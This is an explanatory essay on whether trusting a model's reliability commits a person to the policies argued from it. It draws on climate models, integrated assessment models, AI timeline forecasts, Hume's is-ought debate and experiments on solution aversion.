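# Whether trusting a model's reliability commits one to its policy conclusions

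## Models, forecasts and the steps to a policy

A model is a simplified representation of a system that people use to reason about it or predict it. Climate models simulate how far the planet would warm under different emissions, and forecasting models estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability. Governments and campaigners use both to argue for policies, and people who trust a model but dislike the policy often hear that trusting the model commits them to the policy. Philosophers of science, decision theorists and economists have each studied parts of this inference from model to policy.

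In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the forecast conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing development, and they concluded that a pause or a marked slowing is urgent. Two hypothetical government advisers, Ruth and Tomas, both accept the forecast. They also agree, using invented figures, that launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at the first opportunity would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety research would cut that to 10%. But Ruth wants a pause, while Tomas wants development to continue.

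Tomas counts only people now alive. He takes two numbers from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026): people have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 by holding death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once, with an 80% chance that humanity survives, gives each person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. Waiting ten years raises the chance of survival to 90%, but with a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, about 22% of people die before the launch, and the average falls to about 990. Ruth counts everyone who might ever live, so the higher chance that humanity survives matters far more to her than those 130 years. Tomas and Ruth agree on every probability, so if trusting a forecast commits a person to the policy argued from it, at least one of them must be inconsistent, and it should be possible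 to identify the inconsistency.

Real disputes are messier, and people can evidently agree on the forecast without agreeing on the policy, or the reverse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues give that estimate as their largest single reason for expecting a 2027 arrival. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, accepts it as good evidence that AI is helping to build better AI, but still opposes a ban on using AI that way. He sees almost no evidence of AI planning and building its successor on its own, so he accepts the forecasters' measurement but not their forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts a 2027 arrival at somewhat under 50% and still wants more time.

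### The basic terms

Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, stress that a model has a user as well as a target, and that the user decides what the model is for. They compare models to subway maps. A subway map can distort distances without causing trouble, but one that drew two nearby stations as a single dot would send people to the wrong platform. The test is adequacy for purpose, which means being good enough for one stated use.

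A prediction is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Climate scientists call their conditional forecasts projections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* describes projections as predictions that depend on a scenario of outside influences, such as greenhouse gas levels, and do not assume that the scenario will occur. The 2027 forecast is also conditional. If governments imposed a pause and no superhuman AI researcher appeared that year, the forecast would not have failed.

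Reliability is how well a stated kind of model output has matched, or can be expected to match, what happens. The words "stated kind" matter, because a good record on global average temperature does not pass automatically to rainfall in one valley. Smith and Petersen single out high-resolution climate predictions as a place where talk of reliability needs critical scrutiny. Calibration is a narrower property: events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated and nearly useless. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts, whereas the first superhuman AI researcher can arrive only once. (Climate modellers use "calibration" for adjusting a model's parameters to fit observations; "tuning" is the less confusing name for that.)

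A welfare function combines outcomes for different people and times into a single ranking from better to worse. Ruth's and Tomas's differ in whose outcomes they count; others differ in how much extra weight they give to the worst-off, or in how much they discount later years. A decision rule specifies which action to take when the results are uncertain. A policy conclusion is a claim that a government or other public body ought to take some action, or that the action is better than its alternatives. A bridge premise is any value judgement or rule that someone must add to a prediction to reach a policy conclusion.

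### Three kinds of model

Physical climate models range from a single equation balancing incoming and outgoing radiation to simulations that take a supercomputer weeks or months per simulated century. The large ones divide the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and compute the flows of heat, vapour and other quantities between cells in steps of roughly half an hour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* puts the cells at about 150 km across in 2020. Clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers estimate their net effect from conditions in the cell, such as temperature and humidity. They use this method, called parameterisation, for the small-scale processes that are among the main sources of uncertainty. Each run also needs a starting state and values for outside influences such as sunlight and greenhouse gases. The outputs are physical quantities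 such as temperature, wind and rainfall, and don't include measures of harm or cost.

Integrated assessment models add those. They join climate, economic damage and the cost of cutting emissions in order to compare policies. The best-known small example is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. It contains a growth model, in which capital, labour and technology produce output; an equation for the emissions that each unit of output causes; a compact carbon cycle and temperature model; a damage function, which converts warming into lost output; and a cost function for emission cuts. The parts form a loop, since output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming lowers output. On top sits a welfare function of roughly this form:

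W = Σₜ Lₜ · u(cₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ

Lₜ is the population in period *t*, cₜ is consumption per person, u(cₜ) is the well-being that this consumption yields, and ρ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. A computer searches for the path of emission cuts that makes W largest. The result is a recommendation only because the model includes a welfare function as well as climate science. Other integrated assessment models take a temperature target as given and compute the cheapest way to meet it, so the value judgement lies in the target. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues observe in *Philosophy of Climate science* that the global cost-benefit analyses of Nicholas Stern and of Nordhaus idealise away the question of how costs and benefits should fall across regions, and that ρ has been fiercely debated.

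AI timeline models produce a probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would value above its entire human software engineering staff. The original version estimated the computing resources needed for this milestone from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They came to see huge weaknesses in that method, including that nobody knows what task length, if any, corresponds to the milestone. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long the uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. AI risk models add the chance of disaster. Bostrom's combines the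 yearly risk of ordinary death, the probability that a launch kills everyone, and the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. Unlike a timeline model, which yields only arrival dates, it can yield a best launch date because it also counts expected life-years. Integrated assessment models similarly yield a best path of emissions.

### The argument in full

Written out, the inference from a trusted model to a policy needs five premises.

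1. The model is reliable for a set of outputs, O.
2. O covers what each available policy would cause.
3. The model's probabilities for O are the ones to act on.
4. Welfare function W ranks the outcomes correctly.
5. Decision rule D is the right way to pick among uncertain options, and it picks policy P.
6. Therefore, adopt policy P.

The standard theory of decision, which Bradley and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage's work of 1954, shows how the pieces fit. An action leads to different consequences in different possible states of the world. Each consequence has a utility, a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an action *a* is

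EU(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) · u(a, s),

the sum, over all states *s*, of the probability of the state times the utility of doing *a* in that state. The first three premises supply the probabilities and W supplies the utilities. The usual choice for D is to take the action with the highest total. The formula needs a bar in p(s | a) because, in a choice about emissions, the likelihood of a given temperature rise depends on the option taken. One distribution will not do; the argument needs one for each policy. It also needs more from W than an order of merit. Averaging requires numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another.

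Only the first premise concerns the model's record. The premise about coverage can fail unnoticed, because a forecast of AI progress that assumes no slowdown doesn't cover what would happen if there were one. A person can also consider the model's probabilities reliable without adopting them, because they may have other evidence. Isaac (2013) argues that uncertainty about a model's own predictions is unavoidably value-laden and subjective, and that policy debates go best with models that represent the policy-maker as well as the world. The decision rule is also open to dispute. Bradley and colleagues consider the standard theory inadequate for many climate decisions, because a single set of probabilities can hide how severe the uncertainty is. One alternative they describe is to use several candidate sets of probabilities and choose the action whose lowest expected utility across them is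 highest.

Public arguments seldom spell all this out. To get from the 2027 date to the pause, Lifland and colleagues add several claims: companies are not on track to align such a system (make it pursue the aims people intend); a misaligned system used to build its successors would leave humanity in a very bad position; and China could probably steal the training recipe. These are all predictions that help describe what would happen if development continues. Lifland and colleagues do not state the welfare function or the decision rule, presumably because they expect readers to share them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan similarly identify three separate claims in an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI development: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that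 building the option to slow down is a good response. Their own proposal is to take steps now that would do little harm if the danger proves overblown. This amounts to choosing a decision rule, which a person can accept while doubting the forecast.

### What "commits" can mean

In the strictest sense, accepting a set of claims commits a person to whatever they entail, meaning whatever must be true if they are. The five premises together entail the conclusion if "adopt P" means only doing what the right rule picks. The reliability premise doesn't mention any action, and ethicists have long disputed whether a claim of that sort could by itself entail a conclusion about what to do.

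A forecast can also be evidence for a policy, meaning that it makes it more probable that the policy is best. For someone who thinks companies need several years to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, a forecast that one will arrive in 2027 makes a pause more likely to be the best policy. Such support comes in degrees, and other evidence can outweigh it. It also does not always carry through a chain of inferences. An early date makes early danger more likely, and early danger favours a pause, but the same date may also be evidence that rival developers are too close behind for any pause to hold.

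A person's existing aims can also create pressure to accept a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls people instrumentally incoherent if they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means, and do not intend that means. On the "wide-scope" reading of this requirement, they can restore coherence by taking the means, dropping the end or dropping the belief. The encyclopedia's example is a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. Coherence does not oblige him to kill, because he can give up the throne. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, as reported in the encyclopedia's *Structural Rationality*, goes further and holds that this kind of incoherence need not be a failure to respond to one's reasons at all. The pressure also arises only if the person believes the means is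 necessary. Someone bound for Alaska may coherently refuse to fly if a ship goes there too. Ball expects that AI progress may soon be faster than ever, and riskier as a result, but he favours audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. He can therefore point to these measures as an alternative if someone says that his expectations leave him only a ban.

### The case for commitment and the case against

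A defender of commitment can grant that the argument needs all five premises but reply that most of them are not seriously in doubt. Someone who trusts a hurricane warning, wants to live and has a car has good reason to leave, even though meteorology contains no values. People who trust a climate model or an AI forecast mostly share the aims of those who argue from it, such as preventing flooded cities or machines that nobody can control. Sometimes a policy does acceptably well on every welfare function and every set of probabilities that anyone seriously defends, and then disagreement about values and rules is no reason to reject it. Disliking the policy is no reason to stop trusting the model either, since an unwelcome consequence is not evidence against a forecast. So a person who trusts the model but rejects the policy should explain which premise is false, and it is not enough to say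 that models cannot tell us what to value.

A critic can reply that a model's past success gives reason to trust particular outputs, while choosing a policy requires comparing worlds that mostly nobody has observed. Even the outputs can surprise the people who built the model. Lifland and colleagues report that, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave a probability under 4% to the AI-driven speed-up they now infer from METR's study. One can accept their revised date as the best available and still doubt that anyone knows what a pause would do. Bostrom, whose own model yields launch dates, writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody can set the date directly, and trying to shift it could make the timing worse or cause some other harm. Perfect foresight would not reconcile Ruth and Tomas either, since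 they already agree on every number. To show that either is inconsistent, a defender of commitment would have to show that no one who accepts the forecast can coherently hold that person's view of whose lives count.

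## Whether a recommendation can follow from a prediction

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that moral writers start with "is" statements about God or human affairs and then switch without notice to "ought" statements. He asked them to explain how an "ought" could be deduced from an "is", which seemed inconceivable to him. Philosophers now call it Hume's law that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what somebody ought to do. If the law holds, no forecast entails a policy, however reliable the model, and people can accept the forecast and reject the policy without contradicting themselves.

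### Prior's counterexample and the repairs

The logician Arthur Prior argued in 1960 that the law is false as it stands. His argument relies on the word "or": a true sentence stays true when someone adds "or" and any other sentence at all. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, sets the argument out as a pair of valid inferences, ones whose premises entail their conclusion. Slightly reworded, they run:

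1. Many people in England drink tea. Therefore, either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. Either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Few people in England drink tea. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Hume's law fails whether or not the either-or sentence is normative. If it is, the first inference draws a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is not, the second inference draws a plainly normative conclusion from descriptive premises alone.

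Inferences like Prior's cannot guide policy. Someone who trusts a forecast of rising seas can infer that either the seas will rise or governments ought to tax carbon. But to infer from this that governments ought to tax carbon, they would also have to learn that the seas will not rise, which contradicts the forecast they trust. A defender of Hume still has to explain how Prior's conclusions differ from the ones Hume had in mind.

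Pigden published his own repair in 1989. The first inference stays valid if "are hedgehogs" replaces "ought to be shot". He proved that any moral term that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises can be replaced in this way, so such a conclusion has no real moral content in that argument. In the second inference the either-or sentence is a premise, and changing its moral half alone would make the argument invalid, so there it does count as moral. Pigden's proof does not cover logics that treat "ought" as part of the logical vocabulary, like "not", but Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result for them in 1997.

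Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, instead sort sentences using a common logical model of obligation. The model has a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal, and "it ought to be that *p*" is true when *p* holds in every ideal world. They call a sentence descriptive if changing which worlds count as ideal never affects its truth, and normative if, wherever it is true, some change of ideals would make it false. Prior's either-or sentence falls into neither class, because where the English do drink tea no change of ideals can make it false. The same is true of "if the seas rise, governments ought to tax carbon", which is the kind of sentence a policy argument needs. Peter Vranas objected, as Russell recounts in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, that the 2010 theorem leaves open whether such conditionals follow from facts.

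In a later proof, Russell calls a sentence normative if there is at least one situation in which it is true and a change of ideals would make it false. The conditional about the carbon tax now counts as normative. With this definition, the theorem needs an exception: descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless, in every situation where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every change of ideals. If the exception does not apply, there is a situation in which the premises are true and some change of ideals would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true because they are descriptive, but the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid.

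The exception covers every valid inference from descriptive premises to an "ought" sentence. According to the theorem, when facts alone entail an "ought" sentence, they entail it under any ideals, including monstrous ones.

Many ethicists hold that "ought" implies "can". If so, "cannot" implies "is not obliged to", an inference from fact to obligation that George Mavrodes offered in 1964 as a counterexample to Hume's law. If a model proved that no remaining path of emissions could keep warming under 1.5°C, it would follow that governments have no obligation to keep it there. Russell accepts the inference, which fits her exception because an impossible outcome holds in no ideal world. But models rarely prove that a target is impossible, and a finding that it is expensive, or that politicians will probably miss it, does not cancel an obligation to meet it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg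 Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, counts a related inference, from "necessary" to "obligatory", as a refutation of Hume's law. It is valid in the standard logic of obligation because whatever is necessary holds in every ideal world. But an obligation to let the inevitable happen does not require anyone to do anything.

Accepting a model's forecasts does not, by logic alone, commit someone to a policy. As long as people could either adopt the policy or not, there are ideals on which it is false that they ought to adopt it, and switching to those ideals changes none of the forecasts.

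Pigden warns that this is only a point about logic. Hume had a second law, that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past, and the same theorem covers it. Nobody infers from the second law that claims about the future are neither true nor false, and Pigden thinks the first law gives no more reason to say this about claims of value. A century of temperature records does not entail next decade's warming, so a forecast also needs a premise that goes beyond the data. Anyone who dismisses every policy because it does not follow from the facts should therefore dismiss every forecast too. Many philosophers think that the natural facts determine the moral facts, and Pigden replies only that the sentence linking them is not a truth of logic. Someone who accepts a forecast of famine and sees no reason to prevent it is not being inconsistent, but may still be making a terrible moral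 mistake.

### Bridge premises that nearly everyone holds

The best defence of commitment is compatible with all of this. In 2010 Roger Pielke Jr reviewed books by the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider in *Nature*, and accused both of mixing political advocacy with objective science. The philosopher Gregor Betz replied in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?* (2010) that arguments for climate policy are practical syllogisms, in which descriptive premises identify the consequences of each option and normative premises evaluate them. Often the normative premise is too obvious to state. The finding that a substance is highly toxic is a strong reason not to eat it, because everyone already agrees that dying is bad.

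Betz reads Hansen and Schneider in the same way. They find that continued emissions might cause immense and abrupt changes in the climate, and that people can avoid this at reasonable cost. They presume that most of their fellow citizens want to avoid suffering from extreme weather, famine and migration if the cost is reasonable. A citizen who accepts the findings and shares the presumption is committed to some action, and citing Hume does not remove that commitment. (A bridge premise need not be a personal conviction, since a statute can specify in advance what officials must do if something is found.) Betz uses the same reading to answer Pielke's further charge that the two scientists were being undemocratic. On Betz's account, they were telling citizens that their behaviour would bring about something nobody wanted, which voters need to know to choose well.

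Betz lists the claim that disaster is avoidable at reasonable cost among the scientific results, but science can supply only the size of the cost. Two people who agree on it to the dollar can still disagree about whether it is reasonable, so this apparently factual premise contains a value judgement. Betz acknowledges such disputes, noting that people care to different degrees about suffering that is far away in space or time, that they treat uncertain consequences differently, and that public debate neglects both. According to Brown and Havstad in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Pielke believes that science can lead straight to policy when the science is fairly certain and people share the relevant values. Despite their quarrel, Betz and Pielke both think shared values can allow a recommendation to follow from a prediction, though they disagree about how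 far people share those values on climate.

### How much a shared premise settles

Suppose a trusted model predicts 10 million deaths from warming if governments do nothing, 3 million under a low carbon price that costs $2 trillion, and 1 million under a high one that costs $8 trillion (these figures are invented). Compared with doing nothing, the low price averts 7 million deaths at about $290,000 each. Moving from the low price to the high one averts another 2 million at $3 million each. If deaths and dollars are all that matter, anyone who would spend more than $290,000 to avert a death is committed to some carbon price. That probably includes nearly everyone who says mass death is worth avoiding. But only someone who would spend more than $3 million per death averted is committed to the high price, and the view that mass death is worth avoiding doesn't specify how much to spend.

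However, the shared premise may commit people to more than the slogan suggests. If a government already spends $5 million per life saved on road safety, its ministers need to explain why deaths from warming should count for less before they can settle for the low price. Perhaps they can, for example because many of those deaths are decades away. So which recommendations a bridge premise supports depends on what people actually accept, and their other decisions are evidence of that.

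Brown and Havstad observe that people who agree that climate change is happening and that something must be done agree much less about what to do. People who accept an AI forecast can disagree in the same way. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and wants humanity to survive has reason to want some protection, but that is not enough to choose between a pause, outside audits and tighter security. Even people who share the goal of avoiding mass death can disagree about a pause. Ruth wants one because it lowers the risk that everyone dies, while Tomas can answer that hundreds of millions of people now alive would die of ordinary causes during the ten years of waiting.

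In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (2022), the philosopher Matthew Bennett distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing what an expert reports, from recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because the expert advises it. He describes a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer whose doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. She believes everything the doctor tells her about the disease. But she has recently divorced and gone back to work, the chemotherapy would bring months of severe side effects, and she suspects that the doctor has underestimated how much the job matters to her. She can decline the advice without reasoning badly. Bennett argues that to follow it, she needs reason to think that the doctor has good grounds for believing the treatment fits her values, whether or not the doctor shares them.

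Another of Bennett's cases shows that a shared value may not be enough. A member of the public accepts the epidemiologists' account of the pandemic and agrees that keeping the health service running is a priority, but rejects their plan to minimise hospital admissions because he or she expects the economic damage to leave the health service short of money later. The disagreement is over a prediction about budgets, which an epidemiological model does not cover, so the plan does not follow from the model and the shared goal alone.

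Some evidence suggests that people treat facts and advice differently. *What we should do is…* (Harris and Lawson, 2021) reports two online experiments with about 570 people in total. Each participant read 16 short passages about a respected expert, who either reported facts or said what people should do. In one version of a passage, a physician reported that six treatments with the drug MDMA cut symptoms of depression and anxiety by 40%. In the other, she recommended decriminalising the drug for that reason. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their support for the proposal, how far the passage changed what they knew, and their trust.

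The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Neither experiment found a significant difference between facts and advice across the three questions together. In the first, people who read advice gave lower ratings for support and for change in knowledge, but trusted the expert just as much. The second measured trust in the information instead, and varied whether the passages addressed "you" or "we". Support and trust fell only when the expert said what "we" should do. Harris and Lawson had expected personal advice to meet more resistance, but suggest that people feel freer to ignore it than a rule for the whole community. Some of the lost support may instead reflect dislike of the particular policy described, since decriminalising a drug is a different proposal from using it in a clinic.

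### Rejecting the model to escape the policy

Insisting that trusting a model commits everyone to a policy can backfire, because a listener who believes this and is sure that the policy is wrong can validly conclude that the model is wrong. The mistake is in the premise they share, "if the model is right, we must adopt the policy", which omits the bridge premises. Betz thinks this happens in the climate debate. Because both sides trace disagreement about policy back to disagreement about facts, people who don't understand the science feel compelled to challenge it. He also suspects a less logical motive, which is that people who sense that their way of life does serious harm can relieve the discomfort by denying or ignoring the science.

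*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether disliking a remedy lowers belief in the problem. In one experiment, participants read a scientific estimate of how far temperatures would rise this century and then considered a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the estimate. When it was a free-market remedy, such as new green technology, 55% did. Duke Today (2014), the news service of the psychologists' university, reported that the Democrats' answers did not differ. A further study found the same tendency among people who favoured gun control, who gave lower estimates of violent crime when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

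The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Splitting such a sample by party and remedy leaves a few dozen people in each group, so the gap between 22% and 55% is rough. Later work supports the direction of the effect more than its size. In *Not My Pandemic* (2021), 438 Americans watched a one-minute video about COVID-19 that stressed either government regulation or market competition. Both versions ended with the same forecast for the end of 2020: 280,000 American deaths if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Conservatives and strong supporters of free markets gave higher estimates of the death toll after the market video. But political ideology mattered only for the estimate that assumed people followed the guidelines, and support for free markets mattered only for the estimate that assumed they did not. Because every participant saw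 one of the two remedies, the result could mean that regulation lowered belief in the forecast or that markets raised it.

A larger study, by Dan Kahan of Yale and colleagues, did include a control group. They gave some of their 3,000 participants information about geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and others information about limits on emissions, then asked everyone to judge the same findings on climate change. Readers of the text on emission limits were more polarised about the evidence than both the control group and readers of the geoengineering text (Kahan, *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?*, World Economic Forum, 2015). Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering text did not reflect mainstream scientific opinion. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of what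 accurate information would do, though it can still show that a proposed remedy affects how people read evidence.

In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on issues that did not initially divide liberals from conservatives. Attaching a remedy that one side favours created a division, partly because people exaggerated a problem when they liked the remedy. Solution aversion among sceptics therefore has a counterpart among people who favour a remedy, and liking a policy is as poor a reason to believe a forecast as disliking it is to doubt one. However, Kafka and colleagues measured how important people thought an issue was and how much priority it deserved, as well as whether they believed it was real, and it can be sensible to give a problem lower priority because the only known remedy is bad.

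### When a disliked policy is a reason for doubt

Campbell told Duke Today that a proposed solution logically should not influence belief in the problem. That is generally right. The cost of a carbon tax doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide traps, and the inconvenience of a pause doesn't change how fast AI improves.

The rule needs refining where someone has good independent grounds for thinking a policy wrong. Suppose a person is 95% confident in a model and 60% confident in the bridge premises, and treats the two as independent. The person then becomes certain that the policy they jointly entail is wrong. At least one of the two must be false, and the prior chance of that was 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.43. Confidence in the model should fall to (0.95 × 0.40) / 0.43, or about 88%, and confidence in the bridge premises to (0.60 × 0.05) / 0.43, or about 7%. The person should therefore mainly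 doubt the bridge premises, which were less certain to begin with. Someone who has never noticed the bridge premises in effect treats them as certain, and so would conclude that the model is false.

Even a fall to 88% is too large in most real cases, because few people form a view of a policy independently of the facts. A voter who opposed a carbon tax because they believed warming was harmless should reconsider the tax on hearing a credible forecast of harm. If they keep opposing the tax and trust the forecast less instead, they are using their opposition as evidence for the belief it was based on. Integrated assessment models with a built-in welfare function are a partial exception. An absurd recommendation from such a model shows that something in it is wrong, but the error may be in the welfare function rather than the climate equations.

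A burdensome policy can also justify more checking. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares a patient prescribed a year of gruelling treatment, who may well ask for a second opinion, with one who needs only a pill and may just take it. Both responses are reasonable. Suppose the untreated illness would cause a loss of 100 units, which either remedy would prevent entirely. A pill with a burden of 1 unit is worth taking if the chance of illness is above 1%, while a treatment with a burden of 60 is worth it only above 60%. If the doctor puts the chance at 80% and it is really 50%, the pill is still worth taking but the treatment is not.

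The patient has no reason to think the chance is below 80% before the second opinion arrives, and that opinion could put it higher. Waiting may also let the illness spread. A patient who goes from doctor to doctor until one finds nothing wrong is no longer checking the diagnosis. The same is true of a government that keeps commissioning climate reviews until one is reassuring.

A policy recommendation can sometimes be evidence about the forecasters who make it. If they stand to profit from the policy, or chose uncertain inputs with it in view, their forecast deserves less weight than its technical quality suggests. Elizabeth Anderson's criteria for judging experts, which Bennett discusses, include conflicts of interest for this reason. Listeners can examine how the forecasters chose their inputs, or have someone with no stake in the policy rerun the model, and they have just as much reason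 to do so when they like the policy.

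## Which of a model's outputs its track record supports

The argument from a model to a policy starts from the premise that the model is reliable for some set of outputs. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued since 2009 that evidence cannot support any broader claim about a model. Climate modelers know that parts of their models are false, so no amount of data will confirm a model as a whole. Data can support the narrower hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as estimating global warming by 2050 to within half a degree. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker adds that adequacy depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on the model's fit to the world. A flood model that takes a week to run may be accurate and still be useless to an official who must decide tonight whether to evacuate.

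Winsberg and Harvard give an example from the simplest kind of climate model. The Earth, with radius R, catches sunlight over a disc of area πR² and radiates heat from its whole surface, which is 4πR². Setting the energy coming in equal to the energy going out gives

(1 − α) · S₀ · πR² = σT⁴ · 4πR²

where S₀ is the strength of sunlight, α is the share that the planet reflects, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature. Solving for T gives about −18°C. The actual average is about 15°C, mainly because the equation leaves out the greenhouse effect, so as a thermometer it is wrong by 33 degrees. But it explains very well why the planet has a stable temperature at all. A hotter planet radiates more, and it stops warming once it loses as much energy as it receives. Whether the equation is reliable depends on which of these two jobs someone wants it for.

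### What the climate record covers

Weather forecasters can check their models every day. They can measure the average error, see whether the errors lean in one direction, and count how often it rains when they announce a 70% chance. Climate modellers have far fewer chances to do this, as Winsberg and Harvard explain. Climate is an average over decades, good data cover only a handful of decades, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century repeatedly to see how often an event given a 70% chance happens. A model's agreement with data from the years modellers used to tune it is also weaker evidence than its agreement with data from later years.

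Climate models have projected global temperature well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations within the margin of error, and 14 did after the comparison was adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Some of the original misses were therefore errors about what people would emit, which a physical climate model doesn't predict.

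According to Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, climate models are strongest on large-scale trends over several decades, such as global temperature, sea level and ocean heat uptake. Modellers did not design them to predict the next 10 to 20 years or conditions in small areas, and have not worked out how extra carbon dioxide changes local rainfall. Global average temperature depends mostly on the planet's energy budget, while rain in a valley depends on winds, mountains and clouds smaller than a grid cell. An error that shifts a storm track by 300 km may therefore turn a wet local forecast into a dry one while barely affecting the global average.

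Winsberg complains that research funders ask for the projections climate models are worst at. Agencies in several countries want health, farming and fisheries researchers to include climate projections in their proposals, typically for one place and the next decade or two. A health researcher may have to project wildfire smoke over the next 12 years, although no source offers a responsible forecast of it. The researcher then uses whatever numbers are available, and there are plenty because climate models are, in Winsberg's words, "typically more precise than accurate". He worries that if a health model treats worsening smoke as certain, readers may infer that prescribed burns (small fires set by land managers to prevent large ones) are not worth trying, although the researchers never studied that question.

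Some of the funding calls he lists demand less than his argument suggests. The US National Institutes of Health "encourages" applications on climate and health, and one Canadian programme asks only how to improve public health messages about climate hazards. Others are firmer, and guidance in New Zealand requires freshwater researchers to account for the possible effects of climate change. So there is better evidence of pressure than of a general requirement. But pressure could be enough to cause the harm he describes, and a reader of the resulting study could not easily tell a borrowed rainfall figure from a well-tested temperature trend.

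The damage functions in integrated assessment models have even less of a track record. In a common version, lost output rises with the square of warming. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), the economist Martin Weitzman added a term that stays tiny until warming is severe. At 1.5°C, the loss is about 0.5% of output in both versions, and they differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. At 6°C, the loss is about 8% in the usual version and 50% in Weitzman's. We could not tell the two apart by measuring today's economy, yet they can lead to very different advice on how fast to cut emissions if severe warming is a real possibility.

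Economists can learn something from how past hot years affected harvests and growth. But people respond differently to one hot summer than to a permanent change, and there has been no modern economy in a world 4°C warmer. Someone can therefore have good evidence for trusting the temperature component of a model such as DICE without having much reason to trust the carbon tax calculated with the full model.

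### Model land and small structural errors

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith call the world inside a simulation "model-land". If 20% of a model's runs warm by more than 3°C, the chance of such warming in model-land is 20%. Applying that figure to the actual planet requires an argument that the runs cover the ways the climate could really behave. In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Thompson and Smith distinguish weather-like tasks, where forecasters can compare many predictions with what happened under similar conditions, from climate-like tasks, which extrapolate to unobserved conditions. They describe two ways out of model-land. One is to test the model repeatedly against data that its builders did not use, which works for weather-like tasks. The other, needed for climate-like tasks, is for experts to judge how wrong the model could be and adjust its probabilities.

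In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made an adjustment of this kind to its projections of global temperature late in this century. Its experts gave the range containing 90% of model results at least a 66% chance, rather than a 90% chance, of containing the true value.

Philosophers have disagreed about how bad the error could be. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) imagine someone modelling the fish population in a pond. Let x be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The modeller's rule for the next period is 4x(1 − x), and the true rule differs from it by at most 0.005 in any one step. Starting from 0.3, the two rules give 0.84 and 0.837 after one step, but by the tenth step the modeller's rule gives 0.04 and the true rule 0.35.

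Forecasters usually handle errors in the starting value by running the model from many nearby starting points and reporting the spread of results. This doesn't work when the model's rule is slightly wrong, because every run shares the error and the whole spread can end up in the wrong place. Frigg and colleagues concluded that betting on probabilities from a chaotic model with a small structural error can be ruinous. They had in mind the UK's official climate projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for squares 25 km across, decades ahead.

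Winsberg and Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that an example with fish cannot show this about climate projections. How much a small structural error matters depends on the model, the quantity and the time scale, so critics have to examine the particular projection. Climate projections mostly concern averages, and the two rules for the pond give nearly the same average over the ten steps (0.52 and 0.53), even though their values for the tenth step are very different.

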